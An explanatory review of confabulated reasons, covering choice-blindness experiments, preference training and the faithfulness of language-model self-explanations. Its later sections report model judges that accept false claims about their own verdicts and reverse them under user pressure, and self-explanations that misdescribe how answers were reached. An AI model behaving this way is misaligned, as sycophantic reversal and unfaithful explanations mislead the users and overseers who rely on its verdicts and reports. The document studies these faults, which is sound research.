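# Confabulated reasons in human feedback and in model self-explanations

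## What a reason for a choice is, and how AI training uses reasons

A confabulated reason is a reason that someone sincerely gives for a choice but that did not cause it. Doctors first described confabulation in patients with memory disorders, and psychologists later found something similar in healthy people explaining everyday decisions. It matters for AI because developers of language models pay people to compare model answers, sometimes collect their written reasons, and train on this feedback. Language models also explain their own answers on request. People who train on a rater's reason or trust a model's explanation usually assume that it describes what produced the choice.

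### Cause, justification and remark

A rationale is a rater's written reason for preferring one response to another. For example, a rater might read two answers to a history question, a four-paragraph answer A and a one-paragraph answer B, then pick A and write "more accurate". A reader can interpret this rationale in three ways. It can be a statement of cause, meaning that accuracy made the difference and the rater would have picked B if B had been more accurate. It can be a justification, meaning that accuracy is a reason to pick A, whether or not it influenced the rater. Or it can be a remark about the answers themselves, meaning only that A contains fewer errors than B.

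Suppose that length decided the choice, and that this rater would have picked any four-paragraph answer over any one-paragraph answer. If A does contain fewer errors, the remark is true and the justification is good, but the statement of cause is false. If A and B are equally accurate, the remark is also false and the justification fails. Anyone can check the remark with a reference book, but neither that nor a careful reading of A and B can verify the cause, because it concerns what the rater would have done with different answers.

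Philosophers make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. In its example, a British finance minister has a normative reason to tax sugary drinks, because the tax will reduce child obesity. If she is corrupt, that reason still favours the tax, but she may introduce it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The entry adds explanatory reasons, which can explain an action without favouring it or motivating the person. Length is probably an explanatory reason, since few raters would offer it as a point in A's favour.

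People can also have several good reasons for an action and act on only one. This point is central to the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that reasons are causes. Someone may vacuum early in the morning only because there will be no time later, while knowing that the noise will also annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Likewise, a rater who lists accuracy, clarity and tone may believe all three reasons but have acted on only one.

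The words alone rarely settle which reading is right. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, illustrates this with three imagined participants in a consumer experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people chose among identical pairs of stockings and tended to take the one on the right. All three say they took the brightest pair. Sylvia believed that the pair was the brightest and chose it for that reason, so her explanation is accurate even though her belief about the stockings is false. The pair's position influenced Roberto's choice without his knowing it, so he confabulates. Swati hears the question as a request for a justification and names something that generally makes stockings worth choosing. Bortolotti considers Roberto's case the most plausible reading of the experiment but does not rule out the others.

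Raters of AI text could be in any of these positions. A long answer may look more accurate to a rater, who would then be in Sylvia's position. The question "Why is A better?" on a rating form is close to a request for a justification, so a rater who answers it as Swati did has arguably followed the instructions. In that case, the mistake is the developer's, for recording the answer as a cause of the choice.

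### Confabulation, lying and factual error

The word "confabulation" comes from the Latin *fabula*, a story. In 1889 the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients with a memory disorder who confused "old recollections with present impressions". It is uncertain who first called this confabulation. Dalla Barba and Kopelman (2017), in *Confabulations and related disorders*, name Carl Wernicke (1900) and Karl Bonhoeffer (1904) as candidates, and a French textbook of 1912 credited the term to "the Germans". Bortolotti describes a typical patient, Henry, whose frontal brain damage has impaired his memory. He correctly reports that he is married and has four children. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, though it has been thirty years. When asked how he can have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which they are not. Henry believes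 what he says, and he makes the second false claim only because someone challenged the first.

Clinicians distinguish confabulation provoked by a question from confabulation that occurs spontaneously. Stated reasons for choices resemble the provoked kind in that they answer a question. Researchers disagree about whether the term "confabulation" should cover such reasons as well as the clinical cases. Kopelman has argued for restricting it to false memories in neurological amnesia, because a wider use may group together phenomena with different origins. The psychologist Max Coltheart, in *Confabulation and conversation* (2017), extends the term to healthy people and attributes confabulation to a general "drive for causal understanding". In his view, brain damage causes the strange experiences that patients try to explain, but the explaining itself may be normal.

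Definitions differ too. Some require the account to be false. The philosopher William Hirstein, in *Brain Fiction*, instead requires that the claim be ill-grounded and that the speaker does not know this but should. Bortolotti also prefers ill-groundedness, since a person without access to the relevant evidence could state the truth by accident. That is a fair point, but ill-groundedness is hard to test in a laboratory. An experimenter who controls what caused a choice can show that a stated reason was false, but showing that a true reason was a lucky guess is much harder. The definition at the start of this section therefore requires the stated reason to be false about what caused the choice.

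A confabulator believes the reason they give, unlike a liar. A rater who skimmed both answers, picked the longer one to save time and typed "more accurate" to fill the box has lied, or at least padded the form. A confabulator might type the same words, but the remedies differ. Pay and supervision might reduce padding, but they cannot make a sincere rater aware of a cause that introspection does not reach.

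Factual error is a separate matter. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle has said something false about the world, however it produced the date. AI researchers call many such errors hallucinations. Their term "faithfulness hallucination" can cause confusion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as output that departs from the user's input or contradicts itself. An explanation can do neither and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

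A model can also be wrong about why its action worked. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) compared how often models succeeded at tuning compilers and machine-learning settings with how often their explanations were correct. When the available measurements revealed little about the underlying causes, the success rate was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations. But those explanations were about the software, and a model may still have acted on a wrong theory of a compiler, much as Sylvia acted on a false belief about stockings. The word "sincerely" in the definition also has no settled meaning for models. Applied to a model, "confabulated" means that the stated reason does not match what produced the output, whether or not the model believes anything.

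### How preference training works

Developers use human choices to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this procedure into three steps. First, developers train a language model on example questions and answers until it responds to requests instead of continuing the text. Next, they collect people's choices between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

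A comparison starts with a prompt and two responses. A rater marks one as better, and the result is a pairwise preference, a record that contains the prompt, the two responses and a label. The reward model, usually itself a language model with an altered output, assigns each response a single number r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons, turns two such scores into a probability:

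P(A preferred) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for A gives about 0.73, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the comparisons. This loss is about 1.31 when the chosen response trails by one point and about 0.31 when it leads by one point. Over many thousands of pairs, the reward model learns which features of a text are associated with being chosen.

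In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people want and heavy optimisation exposes its faults. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. Preference training is now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

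The formula does not include the rater's words, so a confabulated reason cannot damage the reward model. The labels still reflect whatever actually influenced the raters. If that was length, a reward model fitted to their labels will tend to reward length, even if every rater wrote "more accurate". Lambert lists length bias among the known hazards of the method.

### Where rationales and critiques enter

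Developers who want more from each comparison than one label can use critiques, which are written statements, by a person or a model, of what is good or bad in a response. A developer can give critiques to a language model, have it revise its response, and train on the revisions. A generative reward model writes a critique of both responses before choosing between them. Developers can train such a model to imitate human critiques, or reward it when its own critiques agree with human ones.

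Many developers who train generative reward models reward only the verdict. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EnGRICH* that this is weak supervision. A guess almost never solves a mathematics problem, because there are so many possible answers, but a guess between two responses is right half the time. A model can therefore write an unreliable critique, reach the correct verdict and receive the full reward, which reinforces the bad critique as well as the verdict. Human critiques can be used to supervise the text itself, but they are expensive to collect. Li and colleagues had them for 12,000 of the 60,000 comparisons in their training mixture.

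Human critiques used this way set the standard for a good critique, so any confabulated reasons in them become part of that standard. The harm this does depends on what the developer wants from the critiques. A critique that correctly points out an error in B can teach a model to find errors even if the error played no part in the rater's choice. But the same critique would mislead a developer who took it as evidence of what the rater values.

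Some developers replace the rater with a model judge, a language model prompted to compare responses. A widely used prompt, which Lambert reproduces, includes instructions to write a short explanation before giving a verdict and not to let length influence the decision. The judge may still favour a response because it is longer and write an explanation that mentions only accuracy.

### How a model comes to explain itself

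A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, computing each one from the text so far. When a user asks why it gave an answer, the model generates its reply in the same way, from the conversation, which now includes its answer and the user's question. This reply is a self-explanation, the model's own account of why it gave an output. No separate component looks up a record of the earlier computation and reports it.

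Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model's self-explanations are open to doubt because the process that produces the answer also produces the explanation, and that process has no access to information about itself. This seems a good reason not to treat self-explanations as readouts of how the model reached its answer, but it is weaker as proof that they must be wrong. Because the same network computes both, whatever led it to favour one response may also shape its explanation. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

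A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer, and the model computes the answer with that text in its input. The trace can therefore help cause the answer, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do, even if the two read much the same. This gives us more reason to trust the trace as a description of how the model reached its answer, but the trace may still omit the route the model took, and some of the written steps may have no effect.

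The order of explanation and decision matters for model judges and human raters too. A model judge's explanation is a reasoning trace if it comes before the decision, and a later account if it comes after. A human rater who clicks on A and then fills in a comment box is also giving a later account. Putting the explanation first has a drawback, however. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that asking for an explanation may itself change the decision, in which case the explanation is for a different decision from the one the model would otherwise have made.

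### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the field's standard distinction between two easily confused qualities of explanations. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's output, and plausible if it convinces people. In the paper's example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge will treat it as the model's actual basis and rule accordingly, whereas an implausible one would at least make the judge cautious.

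Asking readers whether an explanation seems right cannot measure its faithfulness, because readers who need the explanation do not know how the model works. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

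The same limit applies to preference training. A rater comparing two self-explanations sees the texts but not the mechanism behind the model's choice. The rater can therefore pick the more convincing text, but can pick the more faithful one only by luck or if faithfulness happens to correlate with being convincing. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests on similar grounds that training on human feedback may work against faithful self-explanation. This hypothesis about incentives has a human counterpart. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an aim of the explainer and lists justification and persuasion among people's purposes in explaining themselves.

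To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to intervene. They may delete the words that the explanation names as decisive and see whether the output changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that language models often fill in the deleted words from what they learned in training, and that removing even a comma can change an answer, so the result is hard to interpret whether or not the answer changes. They concede that when a model gives the same answer without the words it called decisive, this can count against the explanation. Other tests rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

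Jacovi and Goldberg argued that any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the process it describes, so someone can always find an input on which it fails. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task and set of inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

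## Experiments that secretly swap people's choices

Researchers can detect a false reason by handing people the option they turned down, as if they had chosen it, and asking why they picked it. If someone cites a feature that only the rejected option has, that feature cannot have caused their choice. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden developed a method based on this idea and called the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

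### The face experiment

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter held up two photographs, the participant pointed at one, and the experimenter laid both down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials, the participant then explained the choice while holding the photograph.

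Each participant saw 15 pairs of pictures of women. For the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each visible one, showing the other woman in the pair. The experimenter slid the card hidden behind the chosen picture across the table, while covering the chosen picture with a sleeve. About two seconds after pointing at one woman, the participant picked up a picture of the other.

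The researchers excluded two people who saw through a badly performed trick, which left 354 swapped trials. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of these, or 13%. Afterwards the experimenter asked increasingly pointed questions and then explained the trick. Anyone who said they had suspected something could then pick out the pictures that might have changed. Adding these later detections brought the total to no more than 26%. People who had unlimited time to choose noticed more often than people who had two or five seconds. Whether the two faces looked alike made no difference. Before revealing the trick, the experimenter also described a hypothetical study like this one, and 84% of the people who had noticed nothing said they would have spotted the swap.

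Some of their reasons fitted only the face they had rejected. One participant chose a blonde woman, received the picture of the other woman and said, "I chose her because she had dark hair". A few reasons fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her for her smile. Many more could have applied to either face. For example, a participant who praises the woman's nose may be describing the woman in the picture, the woman they originally chose or neither.

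### Comparing reasons on swapped and normal trials

Participants also explained three choices that had not been swapped. The researchers expected these explanations to look very different from the ones that followed a swap. Raters who did not know which was which scored both kinds for emotion, detail and certainty, and the scores did not differ on any of the three. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of the reports.

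Johansson, Hall and colleagues then looked harder for a difference between explanations on normal and swapped trials. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006), they analysed 391 spoken explanations from 80 new participants, some of whom the experimenter had encouraged to talk for up to a minute. They compared more than 30 measures, including hedges, pauses, laughter, pronouns and verb tenses. Two differed, both only in the longer explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words on normal trials and 7.8% on swapped ones, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. With so many tests, a couple of differences of this size could easily turn up by chance, and neither appeared in the 2005 explanations. The same word counts differed between men's and women's explanations on more than twenty measures, so the method could detect large enough differences.

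The similarity of the reports may only show that style is a poor guide to where a reason came from. The 2006 paper cites research on lying in which software tuned to verbal cues told lies from truths only 60 to 65% of the time, and untrained people did no better than chance. If people who know they are inventing something sound so much like people telling the truth, people who don't know it could easily sound the same. The similarity is therefore not enough to establish the radical interpretation Johansson and colleagues raised in 2005, that perhaps confabulation is the norm, even on normal trials, and truthful reporting is what needs arguing for.

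A false reason on a swapped trial doesn't prove that reasons on normal trials are false. On a normal trial, the participant may remember what was attractive about the face. After a swap, that memory doesn't match the picture, and an experimenter the participant has no reason to doubt asks "why did you choose her?" about a face the participant didn't choose. People who usually report a remembered reason, and make one up only when memory and picture disagree, would produce much the same results as people who make up a reason every time.

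The experiment cannot distinguish these two possibilities, because researchers don't know what caused the choice on normal trials. They know only that dark hair was not the reason for choosing the blonde woman. If another participant picks a dark-haired woman, keeps her picture and says the hair was the reason, the participant may be remembering the reason or guessing it, and the guess may be correct if the participant tends to like dark hair. To find out, researchers would have to vary hair color across many choices, or plant an influence and see whether people mention it.

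Swapped trials show that people can give a fluent, specific reason that has no basis in their choice. Readers can't identify such reasons by their tone or level of detail. These experiments don't estimate how common such reasons are when nothing is swapped.

### From faces to jam, morals and votes

People may miss these swaps because they don't care much about strangers' faces. *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), by Hall and four colleagues, tried the trick in a supermarket, where shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and said which they preferred. The jars had a compartment at each end, so the experimenter could turn one over and offer the rejected jam as the chosen one. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even with very different flavours, such as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

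Experimenters have swapped people's answers to moral questions as well as their choices of jam. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles and others rated current controversies, such as whether the state should monitor email to fight terrorism. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page of the form. When participants turned that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed the same statements with their meaning reversed. The ratings stayed on the page, so a person who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to read email now appeared to agree that it should be allowed to.

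Participants then read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explained their ratings. To rule out a misunderstanding, the experimenter first summed up each position as a question ("so you do agree that…?"). Participants objected on the spot to 41% of the reversals, and a few more said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Still, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed opinion, and many argued coherently for it. The reversals they missed had moved their ratings by an average of 4.4 points, and they missed nearly a third of the reversals even on statements they had rated 1 or 9, the two ends of the scale. People who described their moral views as strong were no better at noticing reversals.

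During the 2010 Swedish general election campaign, the same group changed people's survey answers on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, so that each person's survey placed them in the opposing camp (Hall and colleagues, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Participants caught 22% of the changed answers, and 92% accepted the resulting overall score. When asked again how they would vote, as many as 48% were open to switching coalition, while ordinary polls had found at most 10% of voters open to this.

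McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested religious beliefs in *I once was blind*, reversing people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good. Across three studies, a substantial share of participants endorsed and justified the reversed answers, and believers were no less likely than atheists to notice the reversals.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues reversed the trick by presenting participants' own arguments as someone else's. Participants solved reasoning problems, wrote arguments for their answers and then evaluated a set of arguments that included one of their own. Among those who did not recognise it, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had written minutes earlier. They rejected their bad arguments more often than their good ones, so they weren't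 merely being contrary. People seem to hold a reason to a lower standard when they believe it is theirs, which may be part of why they so easily give reasons for swapped choices.

### Preferences after a swap

The swap can change people's later preferences, which it should not do if they were only going along with the experimenter for a moment. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson and colleagues showed participants the same pairs of faces a second time. After a swap, participants were more likely to choose the face they had first rejected, and at the end of the experiment they also rated it as more attractive when shown it alone. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues in Singapore also found a short-term shift towards the face that people were led to believe they had chosen.

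Secretly reversing people's answers can shift their political attitudes for at least a week. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, reversed some of the answers that 140 people had given on political issues. One group only confirmed the altered answers, while another also gave arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. Both groups had moved towards the false answers when they rated the same issues later in the session and again a week afterwards, and the group that had argued for them had moved considerably further. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same result. McKay and colleagues found that religious attitudes also shifted after the manipulation, by more than one standard deviation.

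So giving a false reason helps shape the next choice, even though that reason did not cause the first one. A later experiment suggests that the effect depends on what people believe they did. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) led people to think that a wrong movement had brought them to the face they wanted. People then rejected that face, often with great confidence, and their later preferences changed too.

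### Did people really fail to notice?

All the detection rates above depend on participants reporting the swap. Someone who notices it but politely explains the wrong picture anyway is counted as not having noticed.

Hall and colleagues designed the moral survey to make it less likely that participants would notice a swap but politely say nothing. They told participants that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions. An answer on a form is also easy to correct, because ticking the wrong box is a common mistake. They cite people's surprise on learning of the trick as further evidence that they hadn't noticed it. Personality tests give little support to the politeness explanation. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, report that measures of compliance and of the wish to look good have consistently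 failed to predict who detects a swap, although other researchers describe the results as mixed.

Their own experiments still show that the social setting matters. In the first, 77 students chose between faces on a computer and justified each choice by clicking a button such as "Eyes" or "Nose". One button read "I chose the other card". Between the eighth and ninth trials, a fake error message stopped the program for two of the three groups, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix it. He acted confident with one group and admitted to the other that he lacked the skills. At the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the unskilled researcher pressed "I chose the other card", compared with 11% of those who had met the confident one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the final swap, the groups no longer differed reliably.

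In a second experiment, an actor in the waiting room criticized or praised the laboratory. In a third, with 442 people online, the welcome message made the research team sound inexperienced or expert. In both, doubt about the researchers raised detection of the first swap, but the effect then wore off. Doubt also made people slightly more likely to report a swap when there was none (3.9% against 2.4% of normal trials online), so it seems to have made them more willing to report swaps rather than better at noticing them. Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a weak signal of error, and that people speak up only when the signal passes a threshold that depends partly on their trust in the experimenter.

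The most serious challenge comes from *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), which looked for people who notice a swap but say nothing. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and the researchers swapped 8 of their choices. The photograph stayed on the screen for five seconds before the participant explained the choice, while a camera measured the participant's pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards, the researchers told participants about the swaps and asked them to identify the swapped pairs.

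Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. They later identified 115 of the remaining 138, and they rarely picked an unswapped pair. The first swap gives the fairest comparison with earlier work, because nobody yet had reason to be suspicious. Ten people mentioned it at the time, but 31 identified it afterwards. Ten participants never mentioned any swap, and nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key.

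Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for the photograph in front of them, although they knew, or at least suspected, that it was not the one they had picked. Their false reasons were insincere, so they were not confabulated. If many people in the earlier studies did the same, many of the reasons recorded in those studies were not confabulated either.

It is hard to tell how many people noticed a swap without reporting it. When Grassi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23 people and black-and-white faces, which were closer to the original materials, participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had let pass. Either they had missed most of the rest, or they had noticed and then forgotten, since people remember unfamiliar faces badly. Participants' pupils widened after both reported and unreported swaps, and with faces they widened even when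 people neither mentioned the swap nor identified it later. Grassi and colleagues interpret this as surprise, which would mean that people had detected the swap. By their account, an earlier eye-tracking study found similar widening and attributed it to mental effort without awareness. Pupil widening is compatible with both explanations, so it doesn't show whether people noticed.

They also concede that people may behave differently when an experimenter makes the swap by hand. A computer can plausibly malfunction, but a card slid across a table seems to leave less room for error, so participants may doubt their own memory or be more reluctant to accuse the experimenter. The 13% figure from 2005 is therefore best read as the rate at which people spoke up immediately. The share who were truly unaware was probably smaller than 87%, but the shifts in later preference and the surprise at the end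 make it hard to believe that nearly everyone was pretending.

*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* concludes that poor memory, another possible explanation, cannot produce the effect alone. For forgetting to explain the face experiment, choosers would have had to lose track of the face within about two seconds, which would be odd if its features had just decided their choice. Poor memory may still help a swap go unnoticed, but the reason given afterwards would be no more accurate.

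The objection that the options were nearly equal is harder to dismiss. Johansson and colleagues varied how alike the faces looked, but they roughly matched each pair for attractiveness, the quality people were judging. Someone who finds two women equally attractive loses little if the pictures are swapped, even if the women look very different. In the second experiment by Grassi and colleagues, people were less likely to report a swap between faces of similar attractiveness, and in both experiments they reported more swaps when they had felt confident in the choice. Some said that they had been torn and now liked the other picture better.

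People may also be more likely to notice a swap when they care about the choice, though the evidence conflicts. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children caught about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and another in which people corrected nearly every altered answer about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports no such effect. Near-equality between the options also cannot explain the result of the moral survey, where people gave a statement the most extreme rating available and then defended its opposite.

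### Can a reason given afterwards create a commitment?

Philosophers disagree about what a person gets wrong after a swap. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, imagine Helena, who tries on a blue dress and a grey one and buys the blue one because it is brighter. The shop assistant packs the grey dress by mistake. At home Helena finds it, believes she chose it, and tells her flatmate that it is the more elegant one.

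The usual interpretation, which they call choice error, is that Helena still prefers the blue dress and is mistaken about both her choice and her preference. The alternative, choice change, is that she now prefers the grey one. She is right about what she wants, but doesn't know that it has changed or why. Dominic Lopes had already interpreted the face experiment this way, arguing that people come to believe they chose a face and that this belief makes them prefer it.

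Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett favour the view that, in at least some of the experiments, participants really do change their choice. They argue that we need a good reason to overrule people who sincerely state a preference and can defend it, and that an earlier choice is not enough because people often change their minds. They also cite the later choices, in which participants stuck with the face they had been led to defend. But participants are not always unaware of the change, since Grassi and colleagues found that some knew they had switched.

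If the swap changes what a participant prefers, "I prefer the grey dress" can become true, but "I chose the grey dress because it was more elegant" is still false, because she chose a different dress in the shop. Most participants were asked for the second kind of claim, about why they had made their choice.

In *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (2015), Derek Strijbos and Leon de Bruin argue that critics of confabulation treat giving reasons as reading one's own mind, which a person can do wrongly. But people also shape their minds by saying what they think. Someone who states a reason takes on an obligation to act in line with it, and others may hold them to it. On this view, a reason should be judged at least partly by whether the person later lives up to it. The political experiments give this some support, because arguing for the altered answer shifted people's views further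 than confirming it did. They also raise a worry about the view, because the commitment began with an answer the experimenter had forged.

In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti defends everyday confabulation more modestly. She grants that confabulated explanations can lead to further ill-grounded beliefs. But people usually have no access to the true cause, so the realistic alternative is to give no explanation. Offering one helps them see themselves as competent and reasonably coherent agents, which she thinks is valuable even when the explanation is wrong.

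These defences concern how reasons help the person who gives them, but other people may collect those reasons to learn about past choices. If Helena has come to like the grey dress, her explanation may predict what she will buy next time, but a shop would learn nothing from it about why the blue dress sold.

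## Swap tests on raters of AI text and on model judges

Rating AI text differs from choosing a face or a jam because the rater has to judge which of two answers would serve someone else better. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) tried the swap on people rating AI text. Wu also told language models acting as judges that they had picked a response they had rejected, and trained reward models on reversed labels to estimate how much damage unreliable choices could do.

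### Raters explaining a response they rejected

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each person read 20 short exchanges with an AI assistant and picked the better of two responses in each. The pairs came from a public dataset of preferences from Anthropic, and no response was longer than a short paragraph.

After half of the choices, a new page showed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. On four of the 20 trials, this was the response the rater had rejected. The page didn't label the response A or B or show the other response, so nothing on it contradicted the heading.

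This produced 200 swapped trials. Raters objected in 18 of them, and the other 182 make up Wu's headline figure of 91% undetected. Wu then compared each written reason with both responses to see which one it described.

| What the rater wrote about | Trials | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response they had chosen, which was no longer on the page | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
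| The response on the page, which they had rejected | 42 | 21.0% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

Among the 182 missed swaps, only the 42 reasons that describe the rejected response are clearly false as explanations of the choice. They are the smallest group.

The 69 reasons that describe the original choice are more surprising, because these raters did not object to the swap but wrote about a response they could no longer see. Perhaps they had already settled on a reason and barely looked at the new page. That reason may still not have caused the choice, since people can remember a feature that did not affect their decision. But these raters would not have written such reasons if they had made them up from what was on the screen. The swap cannot test the 71 vague reasons, because "good response" fits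 almost anything.

The 91% is therefore a rate of unreported swaps and is little guide to how many raters confabulated. The 21% is not a reliable estimate of confabulation either. Some of the vague reasons may also have been confabulated, and some of the 42 may have been insincere, like those of the participants in the study by Grassi and colleagues who knew they had the wrong picture and described it anyway. Paid workers have an extra motive to do this. Wu admitted only people with an approval rate of at least 95% on past work, and they may prefer to describe the response on the screen rather than tell a paying researcher that the website is broken. Marchant and colleagues found that people report fewer swaps when they trust the researchers, which also suggests that some people notice swaps without reporting them.

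### How far to trust the percentages

Showing raters a single response on the page probably made the swap harder to catch. Wu concedes that professional rating platforms often keep both responses in view, so a rater could see at once that the wrong one was marked. Wu also notes that having to write a reason could either make people read more closely or pressure them to write something regardless.

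Many of the pairs may also have been close to ties. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters on only about 63% of comparisons in this dataset, where chance would give 50%. A rater who barely preferred A has little reason to object when the page shows B as their choice, as with the equally attractive faces in the earlier experiments.

Wu gives a confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for the undetected share. This is the 95% interval for 200 independent trials, but 50 people did four trials each, and someone who catches one swap will probably watch for the next. As few as five people could have produced all 18 objections. In the extreme case, where each person's four trials all went the same way, the study would have only 50 independent observations, and the interval would run from roughly 80% to 96%. The clustering makes the figure less precise, but most swaps would still have passed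 without comment.

Language models did most of the coding. Two of them judged whether each rater had objected, and they agreed on every trial, which shows that the rule was easy to apply. But the rule was strict. A rater who wrote only that the displayed response was poor was counted as not having noticed the swap, even though it is odd to criticise a response one has supposedly just picked.

Deciding which response a reason describes takes more judgement. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) compared language models with people as coders of conversations, using a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. On whether a model had held its position, a simple question, the coding models scored 0.84 to 0.91 against Parikh's own labels. On finer descriptions of how the model had held its position, agreement ranged from 0.87 down to 0.21, even after Parikh had reviewed the human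 labels. Wu checked the classifications by hand and had three more language models review the reasons that seemed to describe the rejected response. That review moved 13 of them to other groups, which suggests that there had been 55 before. Wu reports no such review of the other groups, so the 9.0% is more reliable than the split among those groups.

### Model judges told that they chose the other response

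Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models from eight developers, using 200 pairs of responses from the same dataset. Each model compared two responses, chose one and explained its choice. In the next message, the user calmly said the model had made the opposite choice, for example "Great, so you preferred Response B". Another language model then classified whether the model's reply accepted or corrected the user's claim.

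Nine of the 15 judges accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, though the most compliant accepted it in 34%. Most of the models appear to have done far better than the human raters, but they could check the statement against their earlier verdict and explanation, which were still in the conversation. A person with a written record of their original choice would also be hard to fool.

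Wu therefore removed the explanation and left only the choice. Acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason before answering, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that the judges had been matching text rather than monitoring themselves.

The first half of that conclusion seems right, but the second is harder to establish this way because a language model can access an earlier turn only through the text of the conversation. Deleting the explanation removes both the judge's notes and its memory, whereas Wu's human raters lost only their view of the response. The classification also records whether a judge went along with the user, which it might do out of deference. Without seeing the judge's reasons for the other response, we can't tell whether it confabulated any.

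In a further condition, the user described the judge's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the judge should reconsider. The median model reversed its choice in 91.4% of trials. Because of a coding error, two of the 15 models also received the false attribution in this condition. Reversing under pressure is a serious fault in a judge, because its verdict then depends on what the user wants to hear. It differs from choice blindness because the judge is told correctly what it chose and changes its verdict on request.

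The 91.4% may also be out of date, because Wu's judges included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which several generations of models have since replaced. Parikh tested 60 models between June and September 2026 by having a user press the same demand over four turns, such as insisting that 5 × 9 is 54 or asking for a false doctor's note. The models gave way in 22% of conversations in one set of scenes and 34% in another, and newer models gave way less. But in these scenes, the model clearly ought to keep its position. A judge that only slightly preferred A has little reason not to switch to B, so newer judges may still give way more often on close comparisons than on arithmetic.

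### Favouring an answer because it is one's own

People tend to remember and rate an option more favourably once they have chosen it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. If model judges share this bias, a judge that re-evaluates a pair will be biased towards its first verdict.

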